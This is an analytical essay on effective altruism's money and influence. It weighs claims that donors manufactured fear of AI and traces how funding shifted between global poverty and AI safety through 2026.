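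The journal *First Monday* published their full argument in 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they trace the ambition to build AGI back through transhumanism to 20th-century eugenics. They find the same prejudices, including an obsession with IQ, in the present community. They also say billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and that this has motivated much of the research on AGI.

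Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds, that people can test whether a system is safe only if they know what it is for, so a system meant to do everything is unsafe by design. They say companies that build such systems can call themselves "AI safety" organisations protecting humanity's future, and so avoid answering for the workers they exploit, the energy they use and the products that hurt people now.

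Gebru told the Truthdig audience that people who feared superintelligence used to be on the fringe of her field, where she could avoid them, but now led its funding. Her example was Anthropic, which she said had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. Some of the movement's biggest donors did put money into Anthropic, but as investors, who profit when the company grows. Their investment fits her claim that the movement helped build the technology it fears, but it is poor evidence that donors paid to frighten people. The figure of tens of billions is poor evidence too, because it covers donors such as Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop faster.

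Other writers object to the grouping. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and criticises Gebru and Torres for treating distinct philosophies as one movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The objection is fair, but it matters little to the argument about safety language, because a company can use talk of future dangers to escape scrutiny whether or not its founders' ideas descend from eugenics.

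### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks made his version of the charge in November 2025, when he was Trump's "AI czar". According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he wrote on X that distrust of AI in the United States was not organic and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires.

He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who also made the bait and switch charge. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it, and traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried. She put their combined spending at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor, and called the result a top-down movement with no grassroots.

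Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

Neither figure proves much. Weiss-Blatt's billion dollars covers efforts to study or mitigate existential risk, so it includes laboratory research that the public never hears about. China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. To show that the money changed opinion, Sacks would need to compare otherwise similar places or years in which donors spent different amounts.

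Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that the hundreds of separate bodies on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language, but that this does not mean they coordinate. He also said that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the billionaires did not talk about.

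### The grants in Washington

Much of the detail about the money comes from Politico's October 2023 report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022.

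A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people to work on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund congressional fellows. But Horizon's fellows were unusually close to the senators leading on AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing system for AI companies. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

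Politico also reported these grants from Open Philanthropy:

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose or recipient's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Work on AI safety, according to the funder |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 and 2021 | $55 million and $42 million | Think tank on technology policy |
| Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Salaries of the first group |
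| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2 million | Later organised a public letter on extinction |
| RAND Corporation | 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND Corporation | 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |

The amounts come from Politico, though other sources support some of them. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, explained what the OpenAI grant was for. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) gives the same figure for the grant and links it to an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for CSET confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first $3 million.

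The grants in the table total about $151 million. CSET received nearly two thirds of that, and the Center for AI Safety, whose letter was the most obvious attempt to alarm the public, received about 3%. The list is incomplete, but the grants look much more like an effort to supply officials with experts than a publicity campaign.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had by then joined the funder, Open Philanthropy, gave a similar account on the EA Forum as lukeprog. He argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, citing export controls on chips and the EU's draft code of practice. He thought public argument was only a small part of the work. This is a reasonable answer to Sacks's claim about public opinion, but it also confirms that the movement's supporters sought influence where voters would seldom notice.

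### Access, influence and disclosure

Politico had found many of the fellows listed on Horizon's own website, although Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said that paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their link to the funder, the movement or AI companies.

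Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose the offices where fellows worked or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also promised ideological diversity in the document and did not require any worldview. The document supports a mild version of the criticism, because an organisation can attract mostly people who agree with its funder without formally testing their beliefs.

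It is harder to establish how much the fellows changed policy. Heinrich's spokesperson said that his fellow worked under senior staff, and Young's said that his fellow had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about chips and science. The effect may have been larger over time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a description written for donors, says that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

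RAND is the stronger case. Its chief executive was Jason Matheny, who had replied to Carl Shulman's forum post about AI in 2007 and had since founded CSET and worked in the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, said he had shown a proposal for licensing AI to about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked other recipients to keep the document off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said he asked this because the document was unfinished.

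Alstott later testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony, including Alstott's, "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Of the cases in Politico's report, this comes closest to a funded expert frightening a politician, although "underscored" suggests Romney was already frightened. RAND said its rules stopped any funder from influencing its conclusions.

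The critics Politico quoted were mostly on the left, and they shared Gebru's worry about present harms. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and thought Congress would probably get only one chance to regulate AI. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts could study both kinds of risk at once. That is true, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about Congress, which has little time.

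Raji also thought licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the requirements. Levine argued that the rules would instead burden the richest companies and spare start-ups with less dangerous systems. Either could be right, depending on who needs a licence. Requiring one from everyone who works on AI would favour companies with large legal departments, while requiring one only for the most powerful models would mainly burden those same companies. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing in 2023 because it looked like "picking winners", which is evidence against the idea that the whole network wanted it.

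Levine rejected the suggestion that the funder or its grantees were motivated by money. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he worked for Open Philanthropy, but Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Even so, the same small group funded policy research on AI companies, invested in one of them and helped to govern it. Readers needed to know all of this to judge the research.

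### The OpenAI board dispute

On 17 November 2023, a month after Politico's report, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Four directors had voted to remove him. Two of them, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who worked at CSET, had ties to effective altruism. A third, Adam D'Angelo, also sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

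Many people in the technology industry concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a leading AI company because of their fears. The board, however, said it had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, and a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman had also signed the Center for AI Safety's letter on extinction that May, so the dispute was not simply between people who feared AI and people who did not.

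The dispute also brought a wider audience to the movement's opponents, including supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. White's *Effective obfuscation*, written after Altman's return, treats both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual ego and greed. Torres similarly thinks the two movements want almost the same future, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

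### September to November 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He anticipated the charge of manufactured fear, writing that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and adding, "This is not a marketing stunt."

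Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei and the heads of rival companies called for a slowdown within days.

The speed of the response made some people on the right suspicious. DataRepublican recounts in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material* that right-wing influencers on X asked whether the response was a campaign and began to trace the money behind nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates AI models. They repeatedly found links to effective altruism. Donors linked to the movement had funded so much early work on AI safety that anyone who traced the field's money would have found these links, even if nobody had coordinated the reaction to Coxon's post.

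President Trump dismissed the warnings on 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. The Department of War published its "Americanism, not effective altruism" post around the same time. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Gold (2026), in Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a wider campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

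Later that month a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo of Axios obtained it and reported that its author was a Trump political adviser who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and called the family's ties "the Anthropic knot". The adviser also accused the movement of preferring foreigners to citizens, shrimp to families and "future hypothetical people" to the living. The memo also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without tying any of them to Dario Amodei.

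Most of this criticism was about the movement's values. The memo's complaints about concern for animals and foreigners do not help a reader judge whether AI is dangerous, even one who finds concern for shrimp ridiculous. Only the "pipeline" claim was about how people came to fear AI.

The attacks spread to the press and to business. The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to AFP. dossier.today's *What Is Effective Altruism* described the movement as "a secular cult" and brought up Singer's views on newborn infants. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

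Some of Trump's opponents were also hostile to the movement. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that its beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* attacked both the administration and the movement. It argued that longtermism lets rich people treat their wealth as a step towards a more just world, but accepted that some effective altruists fund worthy projects.

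### Whether the money created the fear

A belief can be true even if donors paid to spread it. Health charities funded much of the work that taught people about smoking, and smoking does cause cancer. To show that donors manufactured fear of AI, a critic would have to show that the people spreading the fear did not believe in the danger, or that there would be little fear without the donations.

There is little sign that the fear is insincere. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster AI chips at Google, also resigned because he thought progress was too fast. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if fear were marketing, AI companies would not discourage their own employees from discussing it. This is a good point about employees, but chief executives such as Altman and Amodei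 have discussed the danger in public for years. DataRepublican's theory is also compatible with sincere fear. She thinks the movement's way of reasoning leads its followers to fear extinction, and that they would be just as scared of something else if nobody had invented AI.

People also worried about intelligent machines decades before effective altruism existed. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, also reached his concerns without needing a grant from Open Philanthropy, and he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

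The movement did make worry about AI more common and better organised. Nadav Brandes, the geneticist AFP met at the movement's New York conference, said that without its "pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. Sacks could cite that remark in his own support. Mowshowitz says the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded Representative Greg Casar. Casar was therefore ready to react when Hugging Face was hacked and Coxon resigned.

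The timing suggests that events did more than money to alarm the wider public. The donations go back at least to the OpenAI grant of 2017, but David Shor, a Democratic pollster whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that the importance voters attached to AI rose as much in one week of September 2026 as in the whole previous year. The hacks and the resignation can explain such a sudden rise in a way that a decade of grants cannot. The grants help explain why reporters and politicians could find people who already had an account of what the events meant. Soares had planned to meet one representative in Washington that month, and about six came to ask questions.

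Adelstein's argument that the public worries about other things has weakened since 2025. In Shor's polling, 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, the danger the movement's donors cared about most. Still, 80% expected widespread job losses, a fear that has never depended on effective altruists.

Gebru and Torres's claim that extinction talk serves AI companies has also become harder to defend as a general rule. In 2023 such talk made a company's product sound powerful and its leaders responsible. By September 2026 it had made Anthropic a target of the government just before its stock market flotation, which Axios called worrying for investors. DataRepublican suspects that the companies raised the alarm to get helpful regulation before they went public. They may well have welcomed some rules, but a slowdown across the industry would have cost them sales. The narrower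 claim that companies use distant dangers to avoid questions about present ones does not depend on whether the talk raises their share price.

### Money on the other side

People who want AI to develop quickly also pay to influence opinion. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked several anonymous accounts to Leading the Future, a political fund with ties to OpenAI and to Andreessen's investment firm. An account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X ten days after a related group, Build American AI, filed incorporation papers in Nevada. It posted ordinary jokes until October, when it switched to constant posts about AI around the time the group began campaigning in public. It argued with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic whose account had begun posting about AI on the same day.

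This comes closer to manufactured opinion than anything Politico found in Horizon's programme, because readers could not tell who was speaking or that anyone was paying. Sacks's test would also discredit enthusiasm for AI, since companies and their investors have far more money at stake than the movement's donors do. Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, thirteen times the total that Weiss-Blatt attributed to all the donors. Neither sum measures spending on persuasion, because most of Microsoft's money built products and much of the donors' money paid for research.

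The government's campaign gives reason to doubt that such spending works reliably. Fortune reported that opposition to AI seemed to grow after officials began attacking "doomers", and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The hacks were still in the news, so the poll cannot show that the memes backfired, but the memes evidently did not calm people much.

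The question of who pays will become harder for the movement as its newer donors grow rich from AI. Pirate Wires expects employees of AI companies to give on the scale of ten Andrew Carnegies, much of it through Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Sacks's supporters can say this would multiply the money behind the warnings, and Gebru's can say the industry would be paying its own critics. Full disclosure of grants and shareholdings would let readers see which researchers depend financially on the success of the companies they study, though it would not settle either complaint.

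## Where the money went

Effective altruism has no membership list, so any estimate of how its money is split between poverty and AI depends on whose money is counted.

In 2022 a member of the EA Forum checked the complaint that the movement now cared only about longtermism. The member estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had supplied about 60% of the movement's spending in 2021, and used its grants as a guide to the rest. Global health and development had received more than any other cause since 2012. It still led in grants made since January 2021, though AI had become a closer second.

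A forum member called Tyler compiled a wider tally that year, *Historical EA funding data*. Another member used his spreadsheet to calculate that global health's share of the movement's funding had fallen from nearly 100% in 2012 to 54% in 2022. Funding for every cause had grown, but global health's had grown more slowly than the rest combined.

### The FTX Future Fund

The 2022 figures include the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February and had given out $132 million by the end of June. Its founders meant all of it to improve the long-term future, but according to readers who broke down its grants, about $20 million went to AI, spread over 76 grants, and about $34 million went to building up effective altruism. While it lasted, the fund shifted the movement's spending towards longtermism much more than towards AI.

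Such breakdowns can mislead. The downloadable version of Open Philanthropy's database kept only one label for each grant, so a grant of more than $13 million for AI, made in March 2022, appeared there only as "Longtermism". Open Philanthropy therefore seemed to have made a single AI grant that year, of $1.8 million, and one reader of Tyler's tally concluded that the FTX fund had given ten times as much to AI. Tyler's summary also left out Open Philanthropy's spending on areas such as criminal justice reform, about a fifth of its grants, which made the share of every remaining cause look larger.

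### The cut in support for GiveWell

Critics who say that money for poverty actually fell have a good example in what Open Philanthropy gave to the programmes GiveWell recommends.

| Year | To GiveWell's recommendations | To AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $100 million | – |
| 2021 | $300 million | – |
| 2022 | $350 million | – |
| 2023 | $100 million | – |
| 2024 | $100 million | $168 million |
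| 2025 | $100 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | $1 billion (allocated) | Over $1 billion (expected) |

The AI figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and start in 2024. They cover technical research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and bringing people and organisations into the field). They apparently leave out grants for AI policy, so they are probably too low.

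The drop in 2023 was larger than the table suggests, because the funder had planned to give more. In November 2021 Coefficient Giving (2021), then called Open Philanthropy, announced a tentative plan to give GiveWell's recommendations $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. It gave $350 million in 2022 and $100 million in 2023, a total of $550 million less than planned. In October 2023 it announced the lower figure and described it as a return to the 2020 level.

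Other donors did not fill the gap straight away. GiveWell raised $595 million from all sources in 2021 and only $355 million in 2023, a fall of 40%. So for a time the amount of money for poverty fell, as well as its share. GiveWell then raised $415 million in 2024 and $616 million in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). The 2025 total is a record before inflation, but US prices rose by nearly a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so it probably bought less than the 2021 total. GiveWell thinks the 2025 figure is an underestimate because it stopped trying to track some donations that people send directly to charities.

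### How the answer depends on the count

In 2025, the latest full year, poverty or AI comes out ahead depending on what one counts.

| What to count in 2025 | Global poverty | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's money for GiveWell's recommendations | $100 million | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving's whole global health and wellbeing portfolio | Over $400 million | $351 million |
| Everything GiveWell raised, from all donors | $616 million | $351 million |
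| Everything GiveWell directed to programmes | $427 million | $351 million |
| Number of grants | 128 | Over 200 |

The AI column shows Coefficient Giving's grants throughout. Its last entry covers technical AI safety alone.

The first row best supports the critics. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder directed over $1 billion in 2025, so about a third went to AI and about a tenth to GiveWell's recommendations. Defenders can reply that GiveWell's list is only part of the funder's work for the world's poor, which also includes vaccine research and a programme against lead poisoning. The second row includes these, but its figure of over $400 million, from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), also covers farm animals, and the portfolio contains a fund for housing and economic growth in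 rich countries. The amount for the world's poor must therefore be lower, and may be lower than the amount for AI.

The third row adds the $516 million that GiveWell raised from everyone except Coefficient Giving, which puts poverty well ahead. Whether to include these donors depends on whether giving through GiveWell makes someone part of the movement. Many of them have probably never thought of themselves as effective altruists, but excluding them would also exclude most of the people who follow the movement's original advice.

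Most of this money comes from very large gifts. In 2025, 39 donors each gave $1 million or more through GiveWell, for a total of $360 million, nearly three quarters of what GiveWell received in this way. The roughly 33,000 people who each gave less than $10,000 made up 94% of the named donors and contributed about $32 million. If only these small donors and Coefficient Giving's $100 million are counted, poverty receives about $132 million, far less than AI. The defenders' claim that poverty receives more therefore depends on the gifts of a few dozen rich people, much as the critics' case depends on the decisions of one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz.

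GiveWell's lead also shrinks if one counts the money it spent instead of the money it raised, because it tries to start each year with enough to pay for that year's grants. Poverty is $76 million ahead of AI by money spent, compared with $265 million by money raised.

Counting grants makes the movement look more focused on AI than counting dollars does. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team split $157 million among more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000, while GiveWell's grants averaged more than $3 million. A charity can buy millions of nets with one grant, but AI safety research involves many small teams and individual students. One forum member complained in 2022 that it was easier to get funding for a twentieth-best longtermist idea than for a third-best idea about poverty or animals. Someone looking for a grant or a job may therefore come across mostly AI projects,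 even in a year when poverty gets more money. Both areas have also received much larger grants. Coefficient Giving's largest ever was for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it provided $212 million of a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2026 and GiveWell paid the rest. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

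Smaller funds hardly change the totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for work on global catastrophic risks, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of that, or about $29 million, went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. On the poverty side, The Life You Can Save's *2025 Annual Report* records $24 million in donations to the charities it recommends, up from $20 million the year before. An imbalance can arise without a decision against poverty, as at EA Funds, a group of four pooled funds for small donors. Its global health fund did not grow between 2020 and 2022 while other funds did. One explanation in *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* is that Open Philanthropy sent its growing health budget through GiveWell instead.

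Totals over many years favour the movement's defenders, because they include a long period when hardly anyone funded AI safety. GiveWell had directed more than $3.5 billion in total by September 2026. The comparison is much closer within Coefficient Giving, which had committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations by the end of 2025. Its AI funding comes to $779 million, counting the $260 million that MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 and the figures for 2024 and 2025, but not the 2023 grants. If both plans for 2026 hold, the totals will be about $2 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and at least $1.8 billion for AI, and the 2023 grants could close the gap.

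Funding has shifted toward AI, even on a measure that defenders of effective altruism like. GiveWell directed 2.4 times as much money as Coefficient Giving gave to AI in 2024, but only 1.2 times as much in 2025. GiveWell expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and Coefficient Giving expects the same of its AI grants, so the two would be roughly equal that year.

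### Whether AI grants replaced poverty grants

The 2023 cut is the most likely case of money moving from poverty work to AI. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that the funder had raised its "bar", the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant, because its assets had fallen, it had shifted allocations between parts of its portfolio, and it had found better opportunities elsewhere in global health.

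By Bloomberg's estimate, Moskovitz's wealth fell from a peak of $29 billion in 2021 to $13.8 billion by the middle of 2022, because he still held much of it in Facebook shares. But the funder also cited "shifting allocations", so the fall in wealth was not the whole explanation. It did not say how much of the cut each reason caused, or whether the money went to AI. Good Ventures (2021), the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, wrote that before the boom it had roughly planned to give GiveWell's recommendations 10% of everything it gave. The $100 million of 2025 was almost exactly that share. On this view, the cut ended two unusually generous years. GiveWell had expected a cut and spent carefully in advance.

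Across the whole movement, funding fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes and 23% for animals, after inflation, according to *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), by a forum member called Jacco. This is decent evidence against a wholesale transfer of money from health to AI, which should have raised the longtermist total. However, the 2022 total includes the FTX Future Fund, and its disappearance probably explains much of the 13% fall. Jacco also found that, within the longtermist total, Open Philanthropy's AI grants had grown compared with the previous five years or so, while its spending on other risks had stayed about the same. The movement-wide figures do not settle whether Open Philanthropy shifted its own budget from health to AI.

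Jacco at first wrote that AI was crowding out global health funding in 2025, but withdrew the claim after other members found gaps in the data. The estimate of GiveWell's grants for the year was made by doubling those it had published for the first half. GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more than that, and eventually granted even more. Another reader noticed that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 grants on catastrophic risks. With both corrections, the movement's total funding no longer showed a fall. GiveWell's part had held steady, and other funding had grown.

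By Coefficient Giving's own figures, its total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, from about $640 million to over $1 billion, with some of the increase coming from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. AI grants rose by $183 million, about half of the increase, while the amount for GiveWell's recommendations stayed at $100 million. The growth in AI grants did not require taking money away from GiveWell that year, but Coefficient Giving still chose to give much of the new money to AI and none of it to GiveWell's recommendations. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, acknowledges in the same letter that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

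How much this harmed poor people depends partly on whether GiveWell could have used the money. It started 2025 with $413 million available, raised $616 million more and directed $427 million, so an extra $100 million would probably have gone unspent for a while. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving expected that practical limits would keep GiveWell from spending all of its next gift within the year. But GiveWell adjusts its funding bar to the money it expects. Early in 2026 it lowered the bar from eight times its benchmark to six, which it thinks may allow about $90 million of grants it would otherwise have rejected. If it had expected more money, it could have lowered the bar and hired staff sooner. Its research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. Even modest delays matter, because GiveWell expects the programmes it funded in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives.

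In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. AI grants were growing quickly in the same months, which suggests that AI had not permanently displaced poverty. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation had more to spend, and the funder expected other donors to arrive soon. Money spent before those donors arrive should save lives more cheaply than money spent later, and charities need time to hire and expand.

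AI and global health compete for a budget, but beliefs about AI were another reason for the increase in spending on vaccines and nets. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), advanced AI could make the whole world much richer if people manage it safely, and poor countries would then need less help. A funder that has a fixed sum for global health and believes AI will soon transform the economy should spend the money sooner.

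Critics can point out that the funder calls the increase a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state". If the GiveWell allocation returns to a few hundred million dollars in 2027 while AI grants stay above $1 billion, the old complaint about how the money is split will return. The funder's plans have also changed quickly. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to triple. Both the March forecast and the GiveWell figure from December were out of date by the summer.

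Some people in the movement have the opposite worry, that money for GiveWell will displace other causes. *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, on the EA Forum, called the decision to give GiveWell more money a bad one. Someone in the discussion felt "sticker shock" at the size of the increase and had assumed it would come at the expense of other causes, but became much less opposed after hearing that it probably would not. There is some reason to believe this, at least for 2026. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its AI work, and it can give large sums to GiveWell because GiveWell's staff do the research.

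Outsiders now have less information to check these claims against. Open Philanthropy published a database of its grants, whereas Coefficient Giving shows selected grants on each fund's page, according to another participant in the same discussion, who recommended an unofficial database instead. The totals for 2025 and 2026 therefore come mainly from the funder's own announcements. Some of these report grants committed, which may cover several years, while others report money directed.

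### What AI fortunes may add

Much of the new money that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving expect would come from people who got rich in AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as ot.gr reported from Elizabeth Scharpf's Fortune column. Dozens of the company's current and former staff and investors have signed the 10% pledge and may also give a good deal.

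The pledge could change each cause's share of the money far more than anything in the past decade. The founders have promised $8 billion of every $10 billion they own. If they gave that $8 billion away over ten years, it would come to $800 million a year. If four fifths went to AI safety, that cause would gain $640 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving spent on it in 2024 and 2025 together. If four fifths went to global health instead, GiveWell's programmes could gain more each year than GiveWell raised from all donors in 2025. These are illustrations, because the founders have promised a percentage of their wealth but have not committed it to any particular cause.

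The limited evidence about new donors' preferences does not all point to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Coefficient Giving's outside donors had mostly favoured global health. The number of people who gave GiveWell at least $1 million rose from 26 in 2024 to 39 in 2025, and their gifts more than doubled. But GiveWell groups donors by gift size, not employer, so its report doesn't show whether AI staff account for the increase. People who build AI, or who left a company because it frightened them, may care more about AI safety than earlier donors did. If much of the money passes through Coefficient Giving, as Pirate Wires expects, the funder's advice will also influence how it is divided among causes.

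Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI grants so that organisations would be ready to use new money, and it set up Project Tailwind to find people who want to start AI safety groups. For global health, it announced Launchpad Funds, which offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop a new fund and potentially $50 million or more to launch one. It wants each fund to be able to take in at least $100 million from other donors over the next several years.

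Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the money it expects for global health as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that owners will give away soon, and the share of those gifts that will go to global health. If each number turned out to be half of what the funder expects, global health would get an eighth of the forecast. If each were 50% higher, it would get more than three times the forecast. The funder thinks a much larger sum is as likely as a very small one, and it acknowledges that the donors it planned around may never appear.

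A stock market listing makes wealth easier to give away, but it does not guarantee that pledges become grants. Insiders usually have to wait months before they can sell, and the price may fall in the meantime. Scharpf argues that a promise to give away billions does not excuse reckless greed now. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund lasted nine months.

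## What newcomers were told and what members believed

The founders' forum posts up to 2013 can't show what people heard when they joined later, when effective altruism had a popular book, a website and regular conferences. If the bait and switch charge is right, those introductions should have played AI down. Some did, but from 2017 CEA did nearly the reverse, and members who cared most about poverty complained that it gave their cause too little room.

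### Two books by MacAskill

For a few years, members usually recommended MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) to newcomers. It opens with the PlayPump, a roundabout that was supposed to pump water in African villages as children played on it, and most of its examples come from health and poverty. Global catastrophes come up mostly near the end, in a chapter that compares causes. Savoie (2018), in *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it*, praised the book for covering ideas that almost everyone in the movement would accept.

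Someone who read the book in 2015 would have expected a movement mostly about poverty, and members that year did clearly put poverty first. The book therefore described the movement fairly, but it gave a less complete account of the views of its author, who had written in 2012 that existential risk mattered far more than poverty if one took the arguments for it seriously.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for longtermism from the start. He discusses AI mainly in a chapter on how one group's values could become permanent, and other chapters cover engineered pandemics, the collapse of civilisation and technological stagnation. People who joined because of the book had been told of the movement's interest in the distant future, but they might not have guessed how prominent AI would become.

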